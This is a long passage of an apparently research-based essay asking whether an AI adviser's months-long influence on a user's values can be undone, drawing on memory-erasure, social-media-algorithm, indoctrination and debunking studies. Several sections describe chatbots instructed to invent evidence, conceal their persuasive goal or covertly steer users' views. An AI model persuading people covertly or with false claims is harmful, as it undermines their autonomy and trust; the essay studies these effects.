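Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, labelled the cells that were active while mice learned a fear. They gave the mice a drug that blocks protein production, the same type that Nader and colleagues had used. As expected, the mice seemed to forget the fear, but it came back when the researchers shone light on the labelled cells. A follow-up, *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia* (Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2018), describes this as full recall.

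One explanation is that the drug and the light affect different parts of the memory. As a memory stabilizes, the connections between its cells grow stronger, and an ordinary reminder seems to need this extra strength to activate the cells. The memory's content may depend on which cells are connected to which, and that pattern could survive when the extra strength is lost.

Natural forgetting can be reversible too. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, 17-day-old mice learned to fear a box where they were shocked, then forgot the fear, as young mice usually do. At 63 days old, they froze when researchers used light to activate the cells labelled in infancy. Mice that had been in the box without shocks did not freeze. In *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation*, a 2026 study, mice that had lost sleep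 no longer recognised a mouse they had met. After researchers used light to reactivate the cells linked to that memory, the mice treated the other mouse as familiar in a test two days later, without light stimulation during the test.

Ryan suggests in *Where is the engram* that many patients with amnesia may still have their "lost" memories. This is speculative, since nobody can label the cells in a patient's brain years before an illness. A defender of erasure could also sensibly reply that a memory only a laser can reach does no harm. Ruth doesn't need every trace of the adviser's lessons destroyed, as long as they stop influencing her.

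That reply would be enough for a treatment, but not for a guarantee. The sleep-deprived mice show that an inaccessible memory, once reactivated, can become available again in ordinary circumstances. The company could observe that Ruth no longer acted on what she had learned, but not whether the learning was gone or only inaccessible for now, so it couldn't rule out a relapse.

### From one fear to a value

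A fear learned in the laboratory connects one picture with one shock, and the researcher knows exactly when the person learned it. Ruth's regard for independence rests on about 200 conversations, the arguments in them, her manager's praise, and her habit of asking what each weekend is for. Erasure would work on a value like this only if several things were true, and nobody has shown that they are.

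The company would have to find the memories behind Ruth's changed values. Its transcripts would help, and few therapists have records as complete. But they don't show which parts of her conversations with the adviser stayed with her. An offhand remark in March about her mother's health may have influenced her more than a month of career planning.

The company would have to treat those memories one by one unless they had a common source. Fears sometimes have one. *Propranolol-induced inhibition of unconditioned stimulus-reactivated fear memory prevents the return of fear* reports three experiments with 127 volunteers, who learned that several different signals predicted the same shock. When the reminder was one of the signals, propranolol weakened only the fear of that signal. When the reminder was the shock itself, the drug weakened the fear of all the signals for at least two weeks. Ruth's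 new priority has no obvious counterpart to the shock. If it rested on 20 separate memories and each treatment worked nine times in ten, the chance of removing all 20 would be about 12% (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Removing half might be enough, but nobody knows how many would have to be removed.

Erasing the learning would also mean erasing Ruth's reasons, but propranolol, when it worked, didn't remove what people knew. Suppose the adviser convinced Ruth that she had turned down two good jobs out of guilt. A drug might make that thought less painful, but she could still believe it. Even if she forgot the argument completely, she could work it out again from the same two jobs.

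The treatment would have to leave everything else intact, including whatever the adviser taught Ruth that she is glad to know. It would also need an undamaged earlier state to return to, and if the theory of reconsolidation is right, that state may no longer exist. According to *Mapping memory at scale*, reconsolidation lets the brain add new information to old memories. When Ruth talked to the adviser about Sunday lunches, she was recalling them, and she may have stored them again with the adviser's view of them mixed in. If so, some of what she learned from the adviser is now part of how she remembers her family, and a treatment couldn't remove it without changing those memories.

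Finally, erasing what she learned from the adviser would remove the value only if the value still depended on it. Her job, flat and daily routine in the city may now be enough to sustain her new priorities without that learning.

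## How choices and surroundings keep a changed value in place

People choose their work, friends and sources of information partly based on their values, and these surroundings then influence those values. Ruth's new colleagues admire ambition and she needs her salary to pay the rent, so she has daily reasons to care about her career. The best experimental evidence that surroundings can keep a change in place comes from social media, where researchers can switch an algorithm on or off and see which accounts people choose to follow.

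### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 4,965 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. X offered two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts the person didn't follow. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some participants therefore switched to the algorithmic feed, some switched to the chronological feed, and the rest kept the feed they already used.

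Switching on the algorithmic feed moved people's opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched gave 4.7 percentage points more of their policy priorities to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, their answers were a small but clear 0.12 standard deviations more conservative (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21).

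Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions:

| Opinion after seven weeks | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched algorithm on | Stayed on algorithmic feed | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican issues, as a share of priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky view | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

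The half of the experiment in which people switched it off had 3,759 participants, about three times as many as the other half, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of a reversal. Their index score moved by 0.017 standard deviations, if anything towards the conservative side. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported *p*-value, is roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes the −0.12 that would fully reverse the original shift.

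### The accounts people went on following

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm had a lasting effect because it changed whom people followed. The algorithmic feed contained more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations than the chronological one. Among participants who let the researchers see their accounts, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on were following at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The increase was mainly in follows of conservative activists, with no increase for liberal accounts or news outlets.

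Once someone follows an account, its posts appear in the chronological feed too. The researchers measured this effect by examining participants' chronological feeds after the seven weeks, including those of people who were using the algorithmic feed. For people who had switched the algorithm on, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60%, so switching back then would not have restored their old feed.

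People who switched the algorithm off mostly kept following the same accounts. They saw more posts from news organisations, but the share of conservative content in their feeds did not change significantly. They therefore largely remained in surroundings that the algorithm may have helped to create.

The followed accounts probably explain only part of the result. For every 100 people who switched the algorithm on, fewer than four extra people followed any conservative account, while about seven fewer had a positive view of Zelensky. Some people who already followed such accounts may have added more, but others may simply have been persuaded and stayed persuaded. The evidence about feeds is also limited to the few hundred participants who installed a browser extension.

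A more serious limitation is that the people who switched the algorithm on were not the ones who switched it off, so the researchers never watched anyone change when it came on and then fail to change back when it went off. Users of the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it. They were slightly older and more likely to have been to university. The results held after adjusting for such differences, but these users may also have cared more about controlling what they saw. Perhaps the algorithm affects such people and has never had much effect on those who accept the default.

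The table gives some reason to doubt this. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on held much the same opinions as its long-standing users, as we would expect if the algorithm had changed the long-standing users' opinions earlier and the change had lasted. But two groups that differ in other ways can also have similar averages by coincidence. To find out, researchers could switch the algorithm on for a group of people who use the chronological feed, switch it off again for a random half, and restore the original list of followed accounts for some of that half.

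The experiment also measured opinions about current events, which change more easily than values. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that such identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. The effect over years is also unknown. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the researcher Celia Díaz Catalán says it could intensify or fade.

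### Why an earlier experiment found nothing

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. This does not rule out that the algorithms had influenced those attitudes earlier, because the effects could have lasted after the feeds changed.

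The experiment on X suggests another explanation, that Meta's algorithms had already influenced people and switching them off came too late to reverse the effect. The Meta experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody in it switched an algorithm on for the first time. The platforms also have different owners and content, so an algorithm could influence people on one and not the other.

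Leaving a platform altogether may do more. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarised. This fits the idea that surroundings sustain opinions, because deactivation removes both the accounts someone follows and the algorithm that recommended them. But people who leave Facebook also stop arguing with relatives there and have more free time, and any of these changes might have reduced their polarisation.

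### A small model of hysteresis

A system shows hysteresis when its state depends on its history, so that removing a cause does not remove its effect. For example, a bent paper clip stays bent when you let go of it. A model with two quantities and invented numbers illustrates how the same thing could happen to a value.

Let *v* be how much Ruth values independence over closeness to her family, where 0 is her old level and 10 is the level the adviser encourages. Let *e* be how far her surroundings favour independence, on the same scale. At each step, her value moves a fifth of the way towards her surroundings (*a* = 0.2), because people adapt to the lives they lead. Her surroundings move a twentieth of the way towards her value (*c* = 0.05), because she gradually chooses work and company that suit her:

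new *v* = *v* + *a*(*e* − *v*)

new *e* = *e* + *c*(*v* − *e*)

Suppose the adviser holds *v* at 10 for *n* steps. Ruth's surroundings, *e*, start at 0 and close a twentieth of the remaining gap at each step, so *e* reaches 10 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ). Then the adviser stops, and both *v* and *e* can change.

They move towards each other and stop when they are equal. To find where, note that the sum *c·v* + *a·e* never changes. At each step, the first term changes by *ca*(*e* − *v*) and the second by *ac*(*v* − *e*), and these cancel. When *v* and *e* are equal, the sum is (*a* + *c*) times their shared value, so both must settle at

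(*c·v* + *a·e*) ÷ (*a* + *c*),

using the values of *v* and *e* at the moment the influence stopped. If Ruth's surroundings haven't moved at all, her value settles at (0.05 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) ÷ 0.25 = 2, and most of the change disappears. The longer the influence lasts, the more of it stays:

| Steps that shaped her surroundings | *e* when the influence stops | Where *v* settles | Where *v* settles if someone first resets it to 0 |
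|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 14 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| 60 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

When the influence stops, *v* is 10 in every row. A questionnaire about Ruth's values would then give the same score in every case and wouldn't show how much of the change would last. To predict that, the company would also have to know about her job, her friends and where she lived.

The last column shows what would happen if the company perfectly restored Ruth's old value but did not change her life in the city. After 60 steps of influence, her value would climb back to 7.6 even if the adviser said nothing more.

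People who talk with a chatbot once and then go home roughly fit the first row, which may be one reason so much of the effect on their opinions fades. The difference between the second and third rows loosely resembles the dystonia findings, in which benefits seemed more likely to persist after stimulation stopped if patients had received it for years rather than months. In those patients, though, the lasting change was probably in the brain itself and not in their surroundings.

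How far a value returns depends heavily on the two rates. If the company could put all of Ruth's surroundings back to 0 while her value was still 10, then in the model her value would fall to 2. If the rates were swapped, so that people reshaped their surroundings faster than their surroundings reshaped them, it would fall only to 8. In that case Ruth would go home, dislike it, and soon build another life like the one in the city. Nobody has measured these rates for a real value, and they surely differ from person to person.

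The model also leaves out anything that keeps pulling Ruth's surroundings back towards the old ones. For example, her mother might go on ringing every Sunday whatever Ruth values. If such a pull steadily moved *e* just 1% of the way towards 0 at each step, her value would eventually return all the way, but slowly. The remaining change would take about 87 steps to halve. So old ties that survive could matter a great deal, but they wouldn't reverse a change on demand.

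### Students who stayed changed

In 1934, during the Depression, the social psychologist Theodore Newcomb joined the new Bennington College in Vermont. Its students were young women from wealthy and often deeply conservative families. Converse (1994), in *Theodore Mead Newcomb*, describes how Newcomb followed the students through college and found that they became more liberal with each year there. The change was greatest among those who were most involved in college life and most respected by the other students. Newcomb had helped to organise student political groups, so he was not a detached observer.

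Around 1960, Newcomb returned to the same women, by then in middle age. Their views had changed very little, and those who had become liberal at Bennington had held their views as firmly as those who had arrived liberal. If the college had produced only shallow conformity, the converts should have drifted back further than the others. In the 1980s, some fifty years after the first interviews, Newcomb and the sociologist Duane Alwin interviewed the women again. The research proposal, listed on the grants database Grantome, gave an expected sample of about 400 women.

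The college's direct influence ended at graduation, so something else must have kept the new views in place. Graduates may have chosen husbands, friends and work that suited their politics, which then helped sustain their views. Research on couples suggests that both steps occur. Spouses tend to have similar attitudes, apparently in large part because people choose partners who already agree with them. PsyPost's *Long-term study shows romantic partners mutually shape political party support* reports that partners also influence each other's party support over time.

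But Bennington graduates chose their husbands, and a woman with stronger liberal views may have been more likely both to marry a liberal and to remain liberal. In that case, her marriage would reflect her lasting views rather than cause them. The graduates had also lived through the Depression and the war, so some might have moved left wherever they had studied.

The Bennington students' views might also have lasted simply because the students formed them at twenty. Krosnick and Alwin, in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, describe the "impressionable years" hypothesis that people are highly open to attitude change in late adolescence and early adulthood, and much less so for the rest of their lives. Age could probably also explain why the civil rights workers in a study cited by Erber, Hodges and Wilson changed their political attitudes little over twenty years. If the hypothesis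 is right, Ruth's large change at 41 is surprising, but the hypothesis gives no reason to expect her to change back easily.

### Prisoners who went home

Bennington graduates could choose their surroundings after college, but people politically indoctrinated in prison usually can't on release, because they return to a country where almost everyone rejects what they learned. If surroundings sustain values, their new values should often fade.

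The best-known case is less informative than it seems, because few of the people in it acquired a new value that could fade. During the Korean War, Chinese forces tried to indoctrinate several thousand captured United Nations soldiers through compulsory lectures, group discussions and public self-criticism. Many prisoners cooperated in some way, for instance by signing peace petitions, and the American public came to fear "brainwashing". The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed returning prisoners in 1953 and concluded that there had been virtually no ideological conversion (Schein, in *Brainwashing*). Most of those who cooperated were trying to survive, and they stopped cooperating when they went home.

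The experience still had lasting effects on them. Schein reports that some took weeks or months to feel comfortable in close relationships again. *Spotlight on Edgar Schein* (Hamilton, 2023) describes a later follow-up of 113 former prisoners, in which 22% to 25% said they had learned enough from captivity to be willing to go through it again.

Better evidence comes from Western civilians whom the Chinese authorities imprisoned on the mainland, often for three to five years. In the most effective prison, in Peking, guards put each Westerner in a cell with several Chinese prisoners who were further along in reforming themselves. The cellmates criticised the newcomer day and night until he made a confession they considered sincere. He could not send or receive letters, and nobody around him shared his old beliefs. One prisoner came to think of his cell as "a sort of home". Perhaps 50 Westerners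 went through the full process, and a few told reporters when they were released that they had been spies and deserved their sentences, although there was no evidence that they had spied.

For *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), Schein, Schneier and Barker interviewed 15 former civilian prisoners, including some who had resisted. In one small group, the new attitudes had never fitted with their other beliefs. Within a few weeks to a year of coming home, they decided that they had accepted the attitudes under pressure, and that much of what they had learned conflicted with facts they could now check. Others wavered for years between seeing prison as therapy and as a horror. A third group kept their new outlook. They had become more concerned about poor people and less interested in money and success, and some had dropped old friends they now found selfish or frivolous.

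Schein and colleagues thought the outcome depended on how well the new attitudes fitted a person's other values and whether people at home supported them. They predicted that those who were still wavering would settle according to the relationships they formed later. This is close to the process in the model. The people who dropped their old friends seem to have adjusted their surroundings to match their values.

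However, the evidence for it is thin. The book presents its conclusions as hypotheses, and 15 people are too few to show whether support or fit matters more. In the article, Schein also describes former prisoners who were determined to live by their new principles even if other Americans were hostile, so supportive company can't have been essential for them.

Surroundings may well explain the difference between the prisoners who changed back and the students who didn't, but the groups differed in other ways too. The students were younger and free to leave, and they had adopted views that millions of other Americans shared. Someone who realises that a cellmate bullied him into a belief has a good reason to drop it, wherever he lives. Ruth's case is closer to that of the students, because nobody forced her to talk to the adviser, her new values are respectable, and the people around her share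 them.

### Changes that involve other people

X could easily save a list of the accounts each person followed before the algorithm was switched on, and restore it on request. That might partly undo the algorithm's effect. The company behind Ruth's adviser can't restore her surroundings this way, because they consist mostly of other people, who have made their own decisions since she left.

Ruth's old clinic has hired another physiotherapist, who has moved her children to a school nearby. Ruth's sister needed someone to share the mortgage and sold half the house to a friend. Even with unlimited money, the company could only ask these people to undo these changes, and they would be entitled to refuse. Ruth also has obligations to people in her new surroundings. If she is supervising a trainee and has promised to help a colleague through an operation, going home would let both of them down.

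A divorce would be even harder to undo. Suppose that Ruth had been married, that the adviser's questions had led her to leave her husband, and that two years later the company found a way to restore her love for him. The marriage would also depend on him, and by then he might have remarried or want nothing to do with her.

New friends are a different problem, because Ruth could keep them and still go back to her old values. But as long as those friendships lasted, she would spend her evenings with people who find it odd to turn down a promotion for the sake of Sunday lunch. The company couldn't remove that influence without telling her whom to see, which would intrude on her life far more than anything the adviser did.

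Timing matters more in real life than in the model because real surroundings can change in jumps, as Ruth's did, while the model changes them by small, equal fractions. The day before she signed the contract with the city hospital, Ruth still had her job at the clinic, her share of the house and her place at her mother's table. If she had closed her account that evening, her surroundings might have drawn her back to her old values over the following months. Once she had signed, resigned and sold her share, closing the account would have ended the conversations, but she would still have been in the city.

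## Whether a person can be persuaded back

The company could try using the adviser itself to restore Ruth's old priorities. If eight months of conversation with it moved her away from them, more conversation might move her back. Researchers have tried something similar with beliefs, and at first sight it worked very well.

### A correction minutes after the persuasion

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot that was allowed to invent evidence then argued for or against the theory, usually for five or six minutes. The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. When the chatbot argued for the theory, confidence in it rose by 13.6 points.

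Immediately afterwards, in the same session, people who had heard the case for the theory read a notice that the AI might have used false information. They then talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had been given the whole transcript, including the first chatbot's instructions, and told to rebut every false claim in it. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to nearly six points below where it had started. In a second experiment, where the ordinary GPT-4o did the persuading, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4, ending about three points below where it had started.

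This is a controllable reversal in Pugh's sense, at least for a belief that was minutes old and that nobody had acted on. Costello and colleagues report no follow-up, so it is unknown whether the reversal lasted. Everyone who heard the case for a theory also got the correction, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the notice. Some people may have lowered their ratings simply because the researchers had just admitted deceiving them.

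The correction also seems to have moved people towards what the evidence supports, rather than back to their earlier opinions. One participant who was 49% confident that the government controls behaviour with chemtrails went up to 99%, then fell to 10% after the correction. In a fourth experiment, the researchers gave the same kind of correction to people whose chatbot had argued against their theory, and those people kept their new disbelief. This is a good outcome when about nine in ten of the theories are false, but a company that had promised to restore people's earlier opinions would have failed with both groups.

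### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Older experiments found the opposite problem, in which a correction leaves part of the change in place. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) gave students invented scores on an unfamiliar task, telling real suicide notes from fake ones, and then explained that the scores had been fixed in advance. The students understood this, yet those given high scores still rated their own ability higher than those given low scores did. Observers who had watched the whole procedure, including the explanation, made the same mistake about the students.

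Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, studied why people keep a belief after the evidence for it is discredited. They showed 60 Stanford students the files of two firefighters, one successful and one not, with their answers to a risk-taking test. In half the pairs of files, the successful firefighter was the one who took more risks, and in the other half he was the more cautious one. Some students then wrote an explanation of the pattern. Most of the students were next told that the files were fictitious and that they had been assigned a version at random. Finally, all the students predicted how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky answer to some new questions.

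The two versions produced predictions 80.6 points apart among students who never learned that the files were fictitious. The gap was 36.0 points (45% of the original) among students who learned the truth without having written an explanation, and 67.6 points (84%) among those who had written one first. Each group had only ten students, so these percentages are rough, but writing an explanation clearly helped the belief last. One student who had seen the bold version warned the researchers that they would never convince anybody of the opposite.

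The usual account is that people build a causal story around what they learn, and the story then no longer depends on the evidence. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* describes how such explanations stay available in memory after a retraction and keep supporting the belief. Ruth has had to explain her move to her sister, her old manager and an interview panel. If the company now shows her the pay tables, she may accept them and still feel that a physiotherapist has no future at home, because she long ago worked out why the hospitals there would be short of money.

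Some of this persistence is reasonable. Anderson and his co-authors point out that false evidence can remind someone of a true consideration they had overlooked. But it can't all have been reasonable in their experiment, since the students ended up with opposite beliefs depending on which files they were randomly assigned.

Retractions sometimes work nearly completely. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers led people to believe in an event that never happened, then told them the truth. The share who believed in it dropped from 52% to 6.8%, and was 8% three days later. False memories of the event were rarer but faded more slowly, from 13.8% of people to 11% after the retraction and 6% three days later. *Debriefing works*, which followed people for a week after a study of fake news, also found that belief fell even when people still remembered the story. Perhaps a belief that an event took place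 is easier to give up than a theory about why bold people make good firefighters, because fewer other beliefs depend on it.

Anderson's students heard only that their evidence was worthless, while Costello's participants also heard a case for the other side, which may be why their belief didn't persist. *Effective mitigation* cites several experiments in which people who wrote an explanation for the opposite claim then believed the original one less strongly. So the company might do best to have Ruth argue for the life she left. But the method doesn't ensure that her new arguments would exactly cancel the old ones.

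### What was left of a correction after two months

Costello's participants had held their new belief for a few minutes. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, worked with older ones. They recruited 375 adults who believed some popular myth about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. One group discussed their strongest myth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three rounds of messages, another read a textbook-style passage about it, and a third chatted with the AI about something else. Among people who answered every survey, average belief in the myth, out of 100, was:

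| Group | Before | Right after | 10 days | Two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI correction | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Unrelated chat | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

Compared with their own earlier answers, people in the first group kept 88% of the correction after two months (34.1 of 38.9 points). But belief also fell among people who had only chatted about dogs or firefighters, probably in part through regression to the mean, since the researchers had picked each person's highest rating. After subtracting that fall, the effect of the AI's correction was about 35 points at first and about 20 two months later, so 58% of it lasted. By then, the AI's advantage over the textbook passage was no longer statistically significant.

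Even when the conversation was most effective, people were still unsure about the myth on average, with belief around 50. The conversation didn't affect their belief in other myths. Corbett and Tangen conclude that brief corrections need reinforcement to last. If the company had to reinforce Ruth's old priorities every few weeks, she would again be talking to an adviser that was trying to change her.

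### Warnings and debriefings

A simpler remedy would be to tell people about the influence and let them discount it themselves. The clearest test involves AI writing assistants that suggest the next few words. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) found that an assistant biased for or against social media shifted the opinions of people who wrote with it. Some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci at Cornell University, have since tried to prevent or remove the effect.

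*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing. On a five-point scale, those whose AI assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its view than those who wrote alone. Opinions shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggested words. In the second, researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before having them write about the death penalty, fracking or another disputed topic. They warned some people beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told reporters that "nothing helped", according to *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* in Scientific American.

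Warnings have worked better against chatbots that argue openly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that promoted a policy. The chatbot raised support for the policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label saying the content came from an AI made no real difference, since nearly everyone already knew that. But when people first read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

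These people argued back more, which may explain the difference. Someone who knows what a chatbot is trying to persuade her of can answer it point by point, whereas someone writing an essay is focused on her own sentences and may mistake the assistant's slant for her own thinking. This is a guess, since neither team tested it. In any case, the successful disclosure came before the conversation. The writing study tested a disclosure made afterwards, the only kind that could still help Ruth, and it failed.

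The older research suggests a better version. Ross and his co-authors also tried a "process" debriefing, explaining that impressions tend to outlast the evidence for them, and why. This mostly removed the students' false impressions of themselves, whereas just revealing that the scores were invented had not. The company could do something similar by showing Ruth how often the adviser had asked what she wanted for herself, and telling her that a conclusion can still feel obvious after the reasons for it are gone. Nobody seems to have tried this on a change that built up over months.

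Distrust also makes a later correction harder. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. When people first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, the correction was 28% less effective. Costello's participants did accept a correction from one AI just after learning that another had misled them, but they had no history with either. If the company admits to Ruth that its adviser changed her priorities, she may well discount whatever it tells her next.

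### When there is no error to correct

Anderson and his co-authors write that most people would agree that a belief ought to return to its original state if all the evidence behind it turns out to be worthless. Someone correcting a person's belief can therefore stop once it fits the evidence that remains.

Suppose the company ran Costello's procedure on Ruth. A fresh model would read some 200 conversations and rebut every false claim in them. It would find only the mistake about the pay freeze and perhaps a few smaller ones. Much of the adviser's influence came through questions such as "What do you want from the next ten years?", which the model couldn't rebut because they can't be false.

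An adviser can mislead without saying anything false. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the chatbot to use only accurate arguments. The share of its claims for the conspiracy theories that were false fell to about 6%, but belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points, apparently because the chatbot picked out suggestive facts and left out their context. A corrector can respond by supplying that context. Perhaps Ruth's adviser dwelt on the promotions she had missed and hardly mentioned how much she laughed when she was at her sister's. The company could now remind her of how much she laughed there.

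A conspiracy theory about the moon landing is a claim about what happened, so the missing facts settle it. They don't settle Ruth's case, because even with both lists in front of her, she still has to decide how much a promotion matters compared with an evening at her sister's, and that weighting is what changed. She may have known all the facts on both lists from the beginning.

Some evaluations rest on a single fact and can recover when that fact is corrected. In *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher's Credibility?*, people thought better of an accused scientist after learning that an inquiry had cleared the scientist. Evaluations can also overshoot. In one of the paper's two studies, these people ended up thinking better of the scientist than people who had never read about the case, although the other study found no such difference.

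Overshooting matters more for values than for conspiracy theories. The chemtrails believer wasn't harmed by finishing at 10% instead of 49%. But Ruth cared about her work before she opened the app. If the company's arguments pushed her past her old position, she might give up a profession she had always liked and go home to look after a mother who hadn't asked her to. The company would have no fact to check against to see whether it had gone too far. Changing her mind wouldn't show that it had moved her in the right direction either, since the chatbot in the experiment by Teng and colleagues made people's moral judgements harsher or more lenient depending only on its instructions.

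### Whether persuading back is a second manipulation

Ruth might object to the whole idea. The company has already changed her priorities once without asking. That change may have been an accident of design, but now the company proposes to change them again deliberately, using what it has learned from eight months of transcripts about which arguments work on her. It also has its own reasons for wanting her back as she was, such as an angry sister and the risk of bad publicity.

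A natural reply is that arguing with Ruth isn't manipulating her. If the company tells her what it is trying to do, gives its reasons and lets her walk away, it treats her the way people normally treat each other when they disagree. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr draw on the view that covert influence is objectionable because its purpose is hidden, which isn't true of an open argument. Ruth's sister has been making the same case to her for months, and few people would call that manipulation.

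This seems right, but a company can announce its purpose and still choose its facts unfairly. Ruth couldn't easily catch that. Costello's chatbots made about 35 claims per conversation, far more than anyone could check while typing a reply. It would be fairer for someone other than the company to make the case for her old life, and for her to hear the case for her new one as well.

Telling Ruth the aim in advance would probably also make the company much less persuasive, roughly halving the effect if the result from the UK applies to her. A large field experiment suggests that having the adviser covertly steer her back instead would achieve little. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against their position on universal basic income whenever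 it could do so without arousing suspicion. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved other users' views by 0.36.

The covert chatbot had few chances to steer people, because they rarely talk about basic income. Ruth talks about her work and family most evenings, so hidden steering might affect her far more. But hidden steering is what she objects to, and the company could no longer describe it as an argument she was free to reject.

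The reply therefore supports only a kind of persuasion that can't guarantee Ruth will change her mind, because she is free to reject the argument. She could hear the best case for going home, agree with every fact in it, and still prefer the city without being stubborn or confused.

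## Checking whether a person has been returned to their earlier values

Suppose Ruth does change her mind, and the company announces that she has her old values back. To check, someone would have to compare her present values with the ones she was meant to return to, which could be either of two sets.

### Two baselines that drift apart

Ruth's past baseline is the set of values she held just before she used the adviser. Her counterfactual baseline is the set of values she would hold now if she had never used it. The two start out identical but diverge over time because people's values also change without AI.

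A questionnaire might score how much closeness to her family matters to Ruth, from 0 to 100. At 41, before the adviser, she would have scored 60. Five years later, she scores 40. Without the adviser, she might now be at 70, perhaps because her mother had a bad fall and her sister had a baby. Or she might have tired of turning down jobs and drifted to 50. If the company returned her to 60, she would be less attached to her family than she would have been without the adviser in the first case, and more attached in the second.

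Long-running surveys suggest that drift of this kind is common. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020. For a typical value, the correlation between people's rankings at the start and end was 0.44, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place, though part of the reshuffling is measurement error. Average changes were largest in the youngest generation and absent in the oldest. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) found in two German surveys that as people aged, they came to care more about others, tradition and security, and less about success and power. The averages therefore suggest only a slow drift for someone of Ruth's age, if anything away from ambition, but individuals can change in opposite directions without moving the average.

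The past baseline once existed, so someone could have recorded it. But restoring it would also undo whatever Ruth would have learned anyway, which is a version of the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues warn about. The counterfactual baseline is a better measure of what the adviser did to her because it leaves ordinary growth in place, but nobody can observe it.

### The five years Ruth didn't live

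If researchers decide at random who talks with an AI, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the comparison group shows what the others would have thought, on average, without that conversation. But it doesn't show which people changed. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers assigned people to talk about their feelings for five minutes with an AI or a human, then asked which they would rather confide in next time. The conversation shifted preferences even among people who hadn't wanted to talk with an AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 in every 100 people who had talked with the AI chose the AI for next time, compared with 30 in every 100 who had talked with a human. The number who chose the AI because of the conversation could be anywhere from 10 to all 40, since the conversation could also have put off up to 30 people who would otherwise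 have chosen it.

A statistician could instead predict Ruth's counterfactual score from people who resembled her at 41. If scores have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) of 10 points, about 95% of people fall within 20 points of the average. If scores five years apart have a correlation of 0.5, roughly what the Dutch figures suggest, knowing Ruth's starting score would narrow that range to about 17 points either side of the prediction (1.96 × 10 × √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 17). Scores of 50 and 70 would both be ordinary for her.

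Ruth can't serve as her own comparison either, the way a patient with a brain stimulator sometimes can, because she can't relive the same five years without the adviser.

### Why Ruth's memory is a poor record

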